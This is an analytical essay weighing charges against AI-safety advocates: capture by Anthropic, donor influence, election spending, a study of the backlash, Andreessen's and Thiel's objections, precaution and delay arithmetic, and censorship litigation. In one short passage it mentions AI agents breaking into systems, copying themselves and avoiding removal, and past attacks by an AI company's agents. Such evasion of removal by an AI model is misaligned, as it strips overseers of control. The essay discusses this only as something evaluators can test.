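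In his November essay Amodei also proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace development at the frontier. Whether these would shut out rivals depends on details such as the size of company they cover and who pays the evaluators. Luccioni and LaCroix likewise write that costly licensing and compliance rules may favour established companies "depending on how such measures are designed".

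Some of the harshest accusations against Anthropic now come from people who share its fears about AI. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026 just before the company's shares went on sale, accuses it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The one-paragraph statement does not identify the regulation. Its signatories include Soares and Max Tegmark, who want AI development to stop or slow, alongside Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, and Thomas Wolf of the open-source AI company Hugging Face. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed.

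### What the donors paid for

Sacks made the charge about donors in a November 2025 post. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he argued that distrust of AI in the United States was not organic and that "propaganda money" had produced it. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's mapping of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism: Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count, they have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing the risk. She concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

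The total is plausible. Moskovitz's fortune funds Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), including its $336 million for AI safety research. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million. Together these come to about $1 billion, although the institute also works on dangers other than AI. So Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right that a few people supply an unusually large share of the field's money, and that their choices shape what it studies.

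But the $1 billion covers research as well as advocacy, and much of Open Philanthropy's money pays for technical work, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. In the same survey, the figures were 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. Unless the money also changed opinion in those countries, something else probably explains the low American figure.

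What the public fears is a further problem for the theory, since an expensive campaign about extinction would have achieved little if it left people worried about their jobs instead. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about what the billionaires discuss. Extinction came last among the themes tested in the message-testing surveys, which supports his claim.

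The donors' shares in Anthropic are a better reason for suspicion, because someone who funds warnings and owns part of a company that sells "safe" AI could profit from the warnings. According to Ough, Moskovitz and Tallinn would say they invested to help steer a more careful company. If they used their grants to protect the investment, the groups they fund would probably avoid criticising Anthropic, but several have criticised it. The Center for AI Safety and Soares's institute have both received money from Open Philanthropy, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs. All three organisations, or their leaders, signed the statement against Anthropic in the week it sold its shares. The donors may still influence which questions get studied, but they evidently do not control what their grantees say about the company.

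### Money on both sides of the elections

Opponents of AI regulation also have rich donors. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Including Meta's separate effort, the industry's pledges that August totaled $200 million. Sacks has also endorsed a midterm operation of more than $100 million that promotes Trump's AI agenda, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026).

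By mid-October 2026 Leading the Future was in trouble. It had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested, and Conway regretted donating, according to an aide. The committee had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Bores in a New York congressional primary. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The committee also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

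Committees that favour regulation have raised money too. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First in February 2026. In October, Public First passed another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, in a race for Congress. Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations, and another committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Hashim and Irwin describe a safety coalition willing to outspend Leading the Future. Their account is sympathetic, since Hashim used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, but it relies largely on public official filings.

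Anthropic's donation is good evidence for the capture charge's claim that the company wants influence over legislation. The industry's larger pledges show that other companies want influence in the opposite direction. If paying to promote a view of AI risk makes it suspect, then both views are suspect, and the money gives no reason to prefer either.

### Who amplified the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, a study for the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) reverses the "psyop" accusation by asking whether the attacks on AI safety that followed Coxon's resignation were themselves an organised campaign. With the help of AI tools, he used keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety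 to the "woke left", criticising METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

Each line of attack long predated Coxon's resignation but became much more common after it. Johnston concludes that an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives produced and spread much of the material. The network included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, *All-In*, and the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who regard safety fears as company hype.

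The study is good evidence that people with a financial interest took an active part in the backlash, but much weaker evidence that they were its main cause or coordinated it. Johnston searched for particular arguments and then analysed the accounts he found making them, so the sample could not show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Thousands of small accounts might have mattered more in total. He also did not analyse AI safety supporters in the same way. Presumably their posts also increased after 8 September and some of the busiest accounts belonged to people funded by Moskovitz or Tallinn.

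The timing fits coordination, but it also fits people reacting to the same news. Investors in AI have an obvious reason to attack a proposal to slow it down, and they read one another's posts. Better evidence of coordination would be shared instructions, payments, or identical wording from several accounts within minutes. A fairer comparison would use a random sample of posts about Coxon, sorted by side, and measure how much of each side's audience came from accounts with a financial interest.

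Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, so his choice of keywords and accounts deserves a close look. Like Thayer, he found that interested people spread a message quickly and inferred that someone had organised it. But he is more candid than Thayer, and concedes that there are many well-funded groups on the safety side. He claims only that the accusation fits the accusers as well as their targets, and his data support that claim.

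### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive matters when judging whether to believe a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as Coxon says. If an executive would be 60% likely to issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it should leave the listener's estimate at 10%. The executive's motive makes the warning useless as evidence but does not reduce the probability to zero.

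Suppose the danger has a 10% chance of being real, and a researcher would resign and warn the public 30% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. By Bayes's rule, the warning raises the probability to (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 40%. The figures are invented, but they show why it matters that Coxon, as Alexander notes, probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars, since giving up money makes a cynical explanation less likely.

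It doesn't rule out an honest mistake, and 40% is also too generous because AI companies employ thousands of people, one of whom would probably become frightened enough to resign even if there were no danger. The public hears about that person but not about the colleagues who stayed because they were unconcerned. The agreement of Hubinger and Benton, who still work at Anthropic, helps a little, though they belong to the same professional circle as Coxon.

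The same reasoning applies to people who call the danger a hoax. Sacks and Andreessen invest in technology companies, and Trump has staked much of his economic record on the AI boom. They would probably dismiss the warnings whether or not AI was dangerous, so their dismissals are very weak evidence that it is safe.

Some of the claims can be checked without trusting the people who make them. Amodei has forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet between March and September 2027. Before then, evaluators can test whether agents can break into well-defended systems, copy themselves and avoid removal. They can also study past incidents, as METR did with the attacks by OpenAI's agents.

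## The charge that the language of risk blocks progress and invites authoritarian control

Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and other technology investors argue that the language of risk holds back inventions that would save lives, and that frightened people will give governments powers they can never take back. Even a sincere warning can do harm if people act on it unwisely. In Geuss's terms these are functional charges, so critics have to show that the language of risk has these effects.

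### Andreessen's argument

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen complains of a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He describes his enemies as bad ideas rather than bad people, and lists twelve names for the campaign. Some concern danger and how to handle it: "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle". "Stakeholder capitalism", "social responsibility" and "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for investors) come from business. The rest are mostly environmental: "sustainability", "de-growth", "the limits of growth" and the "Sustainable Development Goals".

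The argument behind the list is spread through the text. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Human welfare depends on economic growth.
2. Only technology can keep growth going, because populations are shrinking and natural resources have limits.
3. The ideas on the list slow technology down.
4. Slower technology means more deaths that technology could have prevented.
5. So the ideas do serious harm.

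Andreessen claims that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and that letting people die for lack of AI is "a form of murder".

The first two premises have a lot of historical support. Life expectancy rose so much in the twentieth century that even the world wars look like brief dips on a chart. The third premise has less support. Andreessen's only worked example is nuclear power, and he lists "patron saints" to read instead of citing sources. His conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that slowing technology causes more harm than it prevents. Slowing technology can prevent harm, as when a regulator keeps a poisonous drug off the market.

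Andreessen comes closest to supplying that premise when he says more technology can solve any material problem, including the ones technology created. This has often been true, but the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, which is the kind of intervention his list disparages. Extinction also differs from pollution because nobody would survive to invent a remedy. For the same reason, markets couldn't correct a mistake that caused extinction by letting the company responsible fail.

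In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) disputes Andreessen's description of his own position. Andreessen's denial of utopianism is hard to reconcile with his hopes for a population of 50 billion or more and the later settlement of other planets. Those hopes also weaken his case against caution, because the more future people extinction would rule out, the less the deaths from a delay matter by comparison. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to show that the risk is tiny or that delay wouldn't reduce it. He promises in the manifesto to explain to fearful people that their fears are unwarranted, but he doesn't give the explanation there.

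The first patron saint Andreessen lists is @BasedBeffJezos, the online name of Guillaume Verdon, who helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. The name is a play on effective altruism. Andreessen endorses accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He takes the term "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land and uses it for markets and inventions feeding each other in an endless upward spiral. But if the spiral were unstoppable, nobody would need to propel it or attack the people slowing it down.

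### Whether the twelve terms belong together

Andreessen says many of the ideas derive from Communism. The origins of the terms that are easy to date don't support this. "Trust and safety" came out of eBay and other internet companies around 1999, and "existential risk", in its present sense, came from Bostrom's 2002 paper. *The Limits to Growth* was a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials. The United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) identifies a precursor of that principle in German environmental policy of the mid-1970s. Andreessen claims people invented the principle to stop nuclear power, but Sunstein's short history describes a rule for environmental policy in general.

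Some of the terms are also compatible with growth. One of the Sustainable Development Goals is economic growth, with a target of at least 7% a year in the poorest countries, which a supporter of de-growth could hardly accept. Under Bostrom's definition, permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe, and Andreessen also names stagnation as an enemy. eBay's trust-and-safety staff helped create a market by making it possible for strangers to buy from one another. Investors who take large risks also practise some form of risk management.

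Each of these terms gives somebody a reason to object to a company's plans even if customers would buy the product. A technology investor will encounter all of them as obstacles and may well see them as one campaign. But product liability also gives people a reason to object, so it should be on the list too, yet David Sacks recommends it as the alternative to AI regulation.

On a more charitable reading, Andreessen objects to how people use these terms, not to safety or ethics themselves. That would be a reasonable complaint about particular companies or officials, but he would need evidence for each term separately. This reading also doesn't fit his view of the precautionary principle, which he calls "deeply immoral" and says would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire.

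### Weak and strong precaution

Whether he is right about the precautionary principle depends on which version he means. Under the best-known weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The strong version comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

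The weak version of the precautionary principle, which tells regulators not to wait for proof of harm before acting, addresses a real failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how regulators often ignored possible dangers, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had yet proved the connection. The weak version probably would not have stopped people from using fire.

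Sunstein objects to the strong version, which he says "leads in no direction at all". Suppose a company wants to release an AI system that designs medicines, and nobody can prove that it won't also help someone design a poison. The strong principle forbids the release. But withholding the system threatens the health of patients who need the medicines, and nobody can prove that doing so is safe, so the principle forbids that as well. Regulating the system lightly carries some of both risks, so the principle also forbids light regulation.

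Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is kinder than new technology, and concentrate on dangers that come easily to mind. Andreessen makes the opposite mistake when he writes that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He considers only the deaths that delay could cause, which is no better a guide to policy than considering only the deaths that technology could cause.

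A middle position uses maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, maximin is absurdly timid. In the encyclopedia's example, one option pays 7 or 6 and the other pays 15 or 5, and maximin picks the first even if the 15 is 99% likely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence;
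- people care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threat is realistic.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein accepts similar reasoning for potential catastrophes whose probability science can't establish. AI arguably meets every condition but the second. A healthy 30-year-old may not care much about faster medical progress, but a cancer patient does.

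Most proposals from advocates of AI safety are versions of weak precaution. The 2023 extinction statement calls for the risk to be treated as a priority, and California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Neither makes a company prove that its model is harmless. Some people hold something close to the strong version, arguing that even a modest chance of extinction justifies an indefinite moratorium. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want a global ban, but their reason is that they are almost certain of disaster. Their argument doesn't depend on a principle about uncertainty, so Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to it. A critic would have to show that they are wrong about the danger of AI.

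### What a year's delay costs

The alternative to a precautionary rule is to compare the risks on both sides. An illustrative sum shows what the comparison depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a one-year delay costs 6 million lives. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, the delay breaks even when it lowers the probability of extinction by 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

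| Assumption changed | Cost of the delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 million lives | 0.07 |
| AI prevents 1% of deaths | 0.6 million lives | 0.007 |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 30 million lives | 0.37 |
| The delay lasts ten years | 60 million lives | 0.73 |
| Years of life count: 10 for each death prevented, 40 for each person lost to extinction | 60 million years | 0.02 |
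| The delay adds 0.05 points of extinction risk from other causes | 6 million lives | 0.12 |
| 10^16 future people count | 6 million lives | 0.00000006 |

In the basic case, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should accept the delay if it removes even a hundredth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk below about one in 1,400 should reject the delay even if it would make AI completely safe. Andreessen is right that people would die because of a delay, and those who call for a pause ought to say so. But except for people who think the risk of extinction is very small, those deaths are few enough compared with that risk that the main question is whether a pause would reduce it at all.

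The harm done by a pause also depends on which systems it covers. If specialised medical AI can keep improving while companies hold back more general systems, patients lose only the cures that specialised systems can't find.

Bostrom, the philosopher who coined "existential risk", makes a more developed case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who already exist, 170,000 of whom die each day, and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have dangerous surgery. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is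 below about 97%. If AI would extend the average remaining life to only 60 years, the threshold falls to 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research improves the odds, he usually finds that some delay is worthwhile if the initial risk is high. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn most from testing the actual system. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research advances very quickly, and achieves little if it advances very slowly.

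The models make short pauses look more harmful than they are. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a constant one in 40 chance of dying each year. For 8.2 billion people, that means about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number.

The simplest model also has a moral problem. It treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, so it would justify killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each, which almost nobody would accept. Bostrom's later models allow for people who value extra centuries less than their next few decades, which leads to somewhat more cautious conclusions, but they still leave out consent. A few companies would be taking the risk for everybody, without the consent a heart patient gives before an operation. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he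 finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom says his results aren't policy recommendations. In his preface to the forum version, he notes that he left out the interests of future generations, which he had earlier used to justify very long delays. Even so, the paper fits poorly with Andreessen's list, because the leading theorist of existential risk used the concept to argue for building superintelligence fairly soon.

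### Fear and world government

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or secret military programmes, and governments enforcing the pause might build "a strong control apparatus" that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, considers this last danger the main one.

Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he predicted a figure who wins power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from the Bible. He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want world government "to stop science". Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave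 the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory* (2026) explains that Thiel regards such people as naive, not as conscious villains.

Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* cites with approval Thiel's remark to an interviewer that "one-world governance" is most people's default answer to existential risks. A version of the argument without the theology would be that a worldwide danger seems to need worldwide enforcement, since a single country that refuses to cooperate can ruin everything. Frightened people would agree to the necessary powers, which would be securitisation on a world scale. But nobody can flee from a world government or defeat it from outside, so if it turns tyrannical, the tyranny may be permanent.

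The argument is serious, and people who study existential risk already accept much of it. Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a permanent world tyranny is one of the dangers he wants to prevent. Thiel accepts that Armageddon is possible, and in an interview for the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* he discussed nuclear and technological threats alongside the dangers of world government. The two sides disagree about how to weigh one possible catastrophe against another.

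Thiel's accusation against Bostrom has some basis. Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been useful or a mix of good and bad, but one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could build a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Out of billions of people, a few would use one, and punishment would come too late. Bostrom argues that only extremely effective preventive policing could protect such a world, and he imagines everyone wearing a device that records sound and video for computers to monitor. Other black balls, such as weapons that reward the state that strikes first, would require strong global governance.

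Bostrom's argument is conditional. He didn't claim that such a technology exists, and he recognised that a tyrant could use the same surveillance. He thought the possibility of such a technology gave some reason to develop these powers, but that other reasons might outweigh it. Critics can fairly reply that a government will be more interested in the powers than in the conditions. But Bostrom now wants superintelligence within a few years, so "to stop science" is a poor description of his aims.

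Thiel's warning applies better to Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose that nations ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. A treaty wouldn't require a world government, and inspectors could monitor a few hundred giant data centres without monitoring ordinary people. Policing research is harder because someone can work out an algorithm at home. If hardware kept improving during a long ban, dangerous systems might eventually run on ordinary computers, and enforcement would have to become much more intrusive. Thiel's warning is therefore strongest against an indefinite ban and weak against a short pause at the largest data centres.

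Thiel's remarks at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026 make it hard to see what restraint he would accept. The National Catholic Reporter reports that he accused Pope Leo XIV of "working for the Chinese Communists" because the pope's call to regulate AI would slow only the American side of the race. So he objects to national restraint because rivals will ignore it, and to global restraint because it resembles world government.

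Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute the theory. Lichtenberg's second complaint, that the theory closes the debate, is more serious. People can hardly discuss whether a licensing rule has good safeguards if they believe its drafters are helping the Antichrist.

Governments also build surveillance without prompting from people who fear extinction. Thiel's examples of an "Antichrist-like system" are tax treaties, sanctions and the monitoring of bank payments, which expanded under the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001. That expansion shows that fear can produce lasting state powers, but the fear was of terrorists rather than extinction. Alarm about AI has so far produced disclosure laws such as SB 53, and in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic,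 the company was trying to limit what the state could do with AI.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a major funder of work on AI risk, shares Thiel's fear of centralized power but thinks that AI itself could create such power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. With AI to watch the population and robots to fight, a few hundred people could control a country indefinitely. If so, speeding up AI may bring authoritarian rule closer. Buterin is also skeptical of the accelerationists' enthusiasm for military technology, because they seem to assume that the strongest country will always use it well.

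He responded to the debate over Andreessen's manifesto in "My techno-optimism", which he also discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He calls his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argues that societies should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack and be warier of those that favour attackers. Fast vaccines and clean indoor air, for instance, reduce the need for lockdowns, and secure software reduces the need to hunt down every hacker. Unchained quotes him complaining that both sides of the AI dispute have "far too many plans to save the world" by giving a small group extreme and opaque power.

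This is the best reply to Thiel, because it treats catastrophe and tyranny as dangers that the same inventions can reduce. But it assumes that defence is possible. Better filters would help against an engineered virus, but nobody knows what would protect people from a hostile superintelligence. Many technologies also help attackers as well as defenders. For example, criminals can exploit the software flaws that an AI system finds for engineers to repair.

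Buterin seems to have seen the problem. In January 2025 he proposed two further measures, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). The first was legal liability for the people who develop, deploy and use AI, which courts could enforce without any new power to watch citizens. Publishing safety plans, protecting whistleblowers and letting outside evaluators into AI companies wouldn't require such a power either. The second was a worldwide "soft pause", a mechanism in industrial computing hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. It wouldn't require anyone to monitor conversations or research, but somebody would have to decide when to use it, and most countries would have to accept the decision. Buterin, a committed opponent of central power, was therefore proposing a small amount of it.

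## The charge that trust and safety is political censorship

Thiel fears that alarm about technology will let governments control what people may do. Critics of trust and safety think this has already happened to what people may say online. In their account, officials and platforms used the language of safety to suppress lawful speech, mostly from the political right. The argument has three premises:

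1. Government officials pressed platforms to remove lawful speech.
2. Moderation fell unfairly on conservatives.
3. Words such as "safety" and "misinformation" were loose enough to hide both the pressure and the unfairness.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Officials might press a company to delete posts from both parties, and a company might favour one party without hearing from any official. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an accusation of unconstitutional censorship, unlike an accusation of unfairness, depends on what officials did. In Geuss's terms, the claim about officials is genetic because it concerns where removals came from, the claim about conservatives is functional, and the complaint about words is epistemic.

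### How critics built the case

In May 2020 Twitter attached a fact check to a post by President Trump about postal voting. Trump responded with an executive order condemning "selective censorship" by platforms. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling on visas for people who work on moderation, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia calls this an early marker of the dispute.

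The critics got their first large set of internal documents in December 2022, when Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, opened its records to Matt Taibbi, Michael Shellenberger and several other journalists. The resulting "Twitter Files" showed staff arguing over whether to suppress particular stories, and FBI agents sending lists of accounts they thought broke Twitter's rules. They also showed that the Trump White House and the Biden campaign had both asked for removals. In a 2023 court filing, Twitter's lawyers, by then working for Musk, argued that the documents did not show government coercion.

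In March 2023 Taibbi and Shellenberger testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan. Shellenberger described a "censorship-industrial complex", adapting President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex". In his account, federal agencies funded or encouraged universities and nonprofits to find objectionable posts and report them to platforms, so that officials got removals they could not lawfully order. Some of these organisations did receive government money or have regular contact with officials. But the phrase makes grants, shared conferences and demands for removals sound like parts of a single system, when they are very different kinds of contact.

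Jordan's committee also subpoenaed the platforms' e-mails, which are better evidence than the testimony. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Jordan that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" his staff for months in 2021 to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not objecting more openly, but said the decisions about what to remove were Meta's own. Zuckerberg had reason to please Republicans ten weeks before an election, but Meta's e-mails from 2021 predate that incentive and support his main claim that the White House pressed hard.

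Some trust-and-safety workers describe a process more muddled than a conspiracy. Pirate Wires' *How Tech Created the Online Fact-Checking Industry* (2025) draws on interviews with 20 workers at large social media companies. One said that "internal politics or vague corporate mandates" drove decisions. At one company, a middle manager with a degree in acting wrote the fact-checking policies. These complaints are about incompetence as much as ideology, and the 20 workers may not be typical, because a hostile publication chose them.

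In August 2026 the same publication ran a much more sweeping essay by the pseudonymous Arctotherium (2026), which describes an internet that was almost completely open until 2015 and then closed in two phases. Arctotherium writes that platforms built rules and moderation teams from 2015 to 2019 and used them against the fringe, then used them against mainstream conservatives and opponents of COVID-19 restrictions from 2020 to 2022. The essay attributes purges to pressure from the press, governments and nonprofits. It argues that atrocities don't cause them by themselves, since a massacre by a white supremacist in 2015 led to removals and a 2023 school shooting did not.

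Pressure surely mattered, but Arctotherium chose the comparisons, and by 2023 Musk owned Twitter, and other platforms were cutting back moderation anyway. Arctotherium also describes the starting point too favorably, because Facebook already had rules against hate speech in 2013. If press campaigns caused most of the change, then much of it wasn't the government's doing, and newspapers have the same right to demand removals as Arctotherium has to object to them.

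### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Jawboning is informal government pressure on private companies to do what officials may not be able to order. Much of it is legal. A public health official can tell Facebook, even rudely, that a post about vaccines is false, but cannot legally threaten to punish Facebook for leaving the post up.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island state commission wrote to book distributors, listing titles it thought unfit for young people and reminding the distributors that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The commission couldn't ban a book, but distributors withdrew the titles, and the Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured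 insurers to drop it. Midpage's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) says the rule from *Vullo* is that a government cannot do indirectly what the law bars it from doing directly.

To decide whether a reasonable person would have taken an official's conduct as a threat, judges look at the tone, the official's power over the company, how the company understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The White House's dealings with Facebook in 2021 are a hard case. Officials sent angry e-mails asking why particular posts were still up. In July President Biden said that platforms were "killing people", and days later his communications director said the White House was reviewing whether they should be legally accountable for what they carried. That sounds like a threat, but only Congress could repeal the platforms' protection under Section 230, and Facebook refused some of the requests.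 The refusals do not settle the matter, because an unlawful threat is still unlawful if it fails.

### What the courts decided, and what they did not

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals brought *Missouri v. Biden* in 2022. On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty of the federal district court in western Louisiana found that the plaintiffs would probably win and barred a long list of agencies and officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, shortened the list but left the main part of his order in place. It concluded that the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the FBI and others had probably coerced the platforms or given them "significant encouragement", which meant becoming so entangled in moderation that the platforms' choices were no longer their own. Its opinion, quoted in the district court's *Consent Decree*, describes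 "unrelenting pressure" that probably had the intended result of suppressing millions of posts.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the lower court 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority, and Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented, according to the National Constitution Center. The decision concerned standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury that the defendant caused and a court order would remedy. Past removals were not enough because the plaintiffs wanted an order governing future conduct. According to FIRE's *Murthy v. Missouri*, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them in response to one of the officials they were suing.

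The plaintiffs failed because the platforms also had their own reasons to moderate. ABA Journal's *5th Circuit 'glossed over complexities,' Supreme Court says* reports Barrett's point that platforms had restricted COVID-19 posts long before the officials got involved and continued to use their own judgment afterwards. In most instances, the plaintiffs could not show a "concrete link" between an official's message and the removal of a plaintiff's post, a phrase Howe quotes from the opinion in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. The plaintiff with the strongest case was Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist who opposed vaccine mandates. Barrett accepted that Hines might barely be able to trace some past restrictions to the White House, but saw no sign that they would recur.

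The Court therefore never decided whether officials had broken the law, but it said that many of Doughty's factual findings "appear to be clearly erroneous". Doughty had written, for example, that Twitter set up a streamlined channel for censorship requests, but the underlying e-mails were about an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter. Doughty and Barrett are both Trump appointees, so party loyalty doesn't explain the disagreement. Alito thought that Hines had standing and that the White House had coerced Facebook, and he warned that the ruling would encourage later officials to do the same.

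The case then went back to Doughty, who in November 2024 allowed the plaintiffs to look for more evidence of standing. They had made little progress when Trump returned to office, and in February 2025 the court paused the search. Meanwhile, one plaintiff, Jay Bhattacharya, became head of the National Institutes of Health, a defendant in the case, and another, Martin Kulldorff, took a post in the federal health department.

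In March 2026 the parties settled. For ten years, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the government's cybersecurity agency may not use threats of punishment to make Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube suppress the plaintiffs' protected posts. The settlement does not cover anyone else's posts, and the agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong if they attach no threat. If they break the agreement, they have at least fifteen business days to fix the violation before the court can order them to retract the offending statement. The settlement does not bind the White House, whose messages were the strongest evidence of pressure.

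By its own terms, the decree "shall not be construed as evidence or as an admission" on any disputed fact, apart from what its text states explicitly. Yet *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, says the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. Schmitt had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general. Some of the opposing commentary is more accurate about the decree's legal force. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* criticizes even the *Washington Post*'s editorial board for treating the settlement as a "forceful affirmation of First Amendment principles".

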